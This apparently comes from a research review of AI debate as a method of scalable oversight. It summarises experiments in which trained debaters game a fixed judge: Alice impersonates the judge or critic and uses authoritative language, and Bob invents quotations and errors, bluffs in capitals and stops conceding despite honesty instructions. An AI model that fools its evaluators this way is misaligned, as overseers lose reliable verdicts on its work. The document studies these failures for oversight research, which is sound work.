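Kenton and colleagues tested a much simpler debate, a maths game in which Alice solves a problem and Bob writes a single critique. The same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles. The frozen judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice starts slightly below that level but soon passes it.

Kenton and colleagues chose maths because they could check the answers, but debate training never used the results of those checks. They compared debate with a baseline that had the judge but no critic, and with training on a verifiable reward:

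| Training | Best accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls steadily |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stable for much longer |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% | No judge |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the verifiable reward, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the baseline's accuracy fell from its peak as training continued, while debate's stayed close to its best level. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when the baseline had peaked and training should stop.

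They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts carry no information. Accuracy can hide a failure. If Alice is right 75% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 75% of the time, even though its verdicts carry no information.

Alice's tricks in the baseline were crude. She began adding text to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice didn't develop the same tricks, although she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

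Differences in learning speed complicate the comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep training stable, and Alice learned to solve problems from only about half of each batch. A baseline that learned four times more slowly might not have become dominated by impersonation in a run of the same length. Low learning rates made text GANs look better in the same way. Slow learning is a less convincing explanation for debate's higher peak, because a slower baseline should reach its usual peak, only later.

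The size of the higher peak is also uncertain. The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because the calculation treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

### Overpowering Alice by exploiting the judge

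In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost all problems because the judge preferred longer text. Alice could already solve well over half of the problems, so Bob should not have won that often.

Bob overpowered Alice by exploiting the judge, so two failures happened at once. Weakening Bob could have rebalanced the win rates while leaving the judge just as easy to fool.

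Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit. This restored the balance and stopped the trick he had been using, but it didn't make him honest. At 150 words, he used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. A short limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them.

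They then made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his accusations in capital letters, which easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply, she used capitals and accusations too.

Yet the judge's verdicts were most reliable when Alice could reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and with a reply it almost matched her accuracy under the ordinary judge with only a critique. Both players were exploiting the judge, but their exchange still gave it more useful information than Alice's solution alone. Slower learning may have contributed here too, because with three turns only about a third of the training samples taught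 Alice to solve problems.

In another experiment, Alice had instructions to give wrong answers. She gradually learned to ignore them because correct solutions won more often, and she eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. But when Bob had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

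The reward also overrode instructions to be honest. Bob's usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because conceding gave Alice the win. He looked for steps she had actually skipped, but also for ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. A second prompt that asked only for the best evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour.

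Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Kenton and colleagues tested part of this by freezing Alice and training only Bob, using the known answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too hard to change.

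### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

These two results can occur together. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a bluffing critic lowers these rates to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is four times as likely to win as a wrong one. The model that writes the solutions is still rewarded more often for correct ones, although it has fewer wins to learn from.

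Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used easier maths problems, most of which their model could already solve, and their judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken their model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiments, Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all of the models' parameters.

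Easy problems give a critic a strong reason to bluff. If 95% of solutions are correct, an honest critic facing an accurate judge wins only 5% of debates, so almost all further wins have to come from misleading the judge. On harder problems, a critic can win more often by finding real errors.

Word limits may matter as much as difficulty. On Kenton and colleagues' harder problems, Bob still dominated until they limited the length of his critiques, and he bluffed when the judge was weak. The critics in the two experiments therefore behaved more alike than the main results suggest. Testing the easier problems with Kenton and colleagues' word limits would help separate the two explanations.

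In earlier work, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained models to argue about long reading passages. The models had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the researchers measured the judge's accuracy instead of the debaters'. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had learned to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, called consultancy, did not improve the judge's accuracy.

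This result depended on careful work on the judge. In preliminary experiments, NYU's Alignment Research Group had found that judge accuracy also rose with debater skill in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features. A talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes a different problem in earlier research, where the judge believed a lone persuader about 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was then the only method with a significant positive result.

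### When does a critic help?

Testing a debate without training takes much less compute, and it can show whether a critic gives the judge useful information to begin with. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second could agree or disagree with it.

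The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is more valuable for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the error.

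In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic took part. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

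Even a judge that checks can depend too much on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, compared cases where the critic was right and wrong. For the one successful programming pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was often simply accepting the critic's opinion. The drop somewhat exaggerates the problem, because critics are more likely to be wrong about difficult questions.

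A commenter objected that this wasn't adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree and had no reason to mislead anyone. Elasky and colleagues accepted the point. Their results show that a better-informed critic can help a weak judge, but not what happens when training rewards that critic for winning.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to imitate the effect of training without changing any model. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a judge score the results. It then simulated a better debater by choosing the best of several random samples. If a player has N answers ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) and keeps the best of n samples, the chance that it ends up with the answer ranked r is

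(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 answers and ten samples, the chance of choosing the top answer rises from 2% to 18%. The critic chooses the same way, but favours the critiques that most weaken the solution.

When solutions to programming problems were chosen only for their appeal to the judge, they won more often but were less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic largely removed this problem. Choosing better critiques made no measurable further difference on programming problems, formal proofs or visual puzzles. A reply from the first debater raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made almost no difference.

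These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, where using a critic that didn't learn worked about as well as using no critic, or worse. This may be because training can find a trick that works on every problem, while Arcadia's method only chooses among existing answers to one problem at a time. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas each maths problem needs more specific skills. A model that learns one of the judge's weaknesses can therefore exploit it on almost any question, and a critic that doesn't learn may not counter it.

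Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the debaters had no private reasoning. Its method also becomes too noisy to detect small benefits when selection is very strong. The study is therefore evidence that having a critic matters, but weak evidence that training the critic doesn't matter.

### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known claims about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single persuader barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

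Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that change could be due to chance. The comparison with people is uneven, because most of these models started out far more accurate and so had more room to fall than to improve. People were right only slightly more than half the time, even after the debate.

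Judging in panels improved accuracy more for people than for AI models. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting among copies of one AI model did not improve accuracy significantly. When three copies discussed the question, a copy in the minority gave up its answer more often when it was right (25.8%) than when it was wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up their answers more often when they were wrong.

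This matters for training with a fixed judge. Taking eight votes from the same model, as Kenton and colleagues did, averages out random variation but can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Judges from different model families might share fewer mistakes.

Another possibility is to stop rewarding persuasion. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models change their positions and look for the exact point on which they disagreed. Weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the researchers assumed that the models would generally reason honestly, which might not hold in the cases debate is meant for, and they note that a dishonest model could undermine either method.

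### How the predictions fared

Both debaters learned through policy gradients once the game was balanced, as predicted. To see when learning happened, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of the run and Bob for roughly the first 25%. The prediction that a one-sided game would stop both players from learning remains largely untested, because the main runs began only after word limits had fixed the imbalance.

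The prediction about unequal roles was more accurate than the comparison with Go. Alice and Bob shared weights, but Bob had the easier task and dominated until the researchers changed the rules.

Mode collapse was clearest without a critic, when almost every solution impersonated another participant. With a critic, Bob settled on two main kinds of objection. This lack of variety matters less in debate than in attack training, but the objections need to be true, and many of Bob's were false.

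The same matches between versions of the players showed no clear cycling. But each version met only opponents from within 5% of its point in training, so the test could miss a slower cycle, such as Bob gradually forgetting how to expose an early trick. OpenAI's check for forgetting in GPT-Red compared versions from much further apart. Matches within one run also don't show whether a newly trained critic could beat the final Alice, the way new adversaries beat KataGo.

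Without a critic, the prediction about fixed judges held, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. It also held for Bob, who exploited the judge whenever the rules allowed it. The prediction for adding an opponent was that it would delay the damage only if exposing a trick was easier than using one. With the ordinary judge and short critiques, adding Bob did delay the damage, but Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Bob may have exposed Alice's tricks, or his objections may have made the judge recheck the mathematics. The first explanation would fit the original case for debate, but the second effect might occur only on problems that the judge can partly solve itself.
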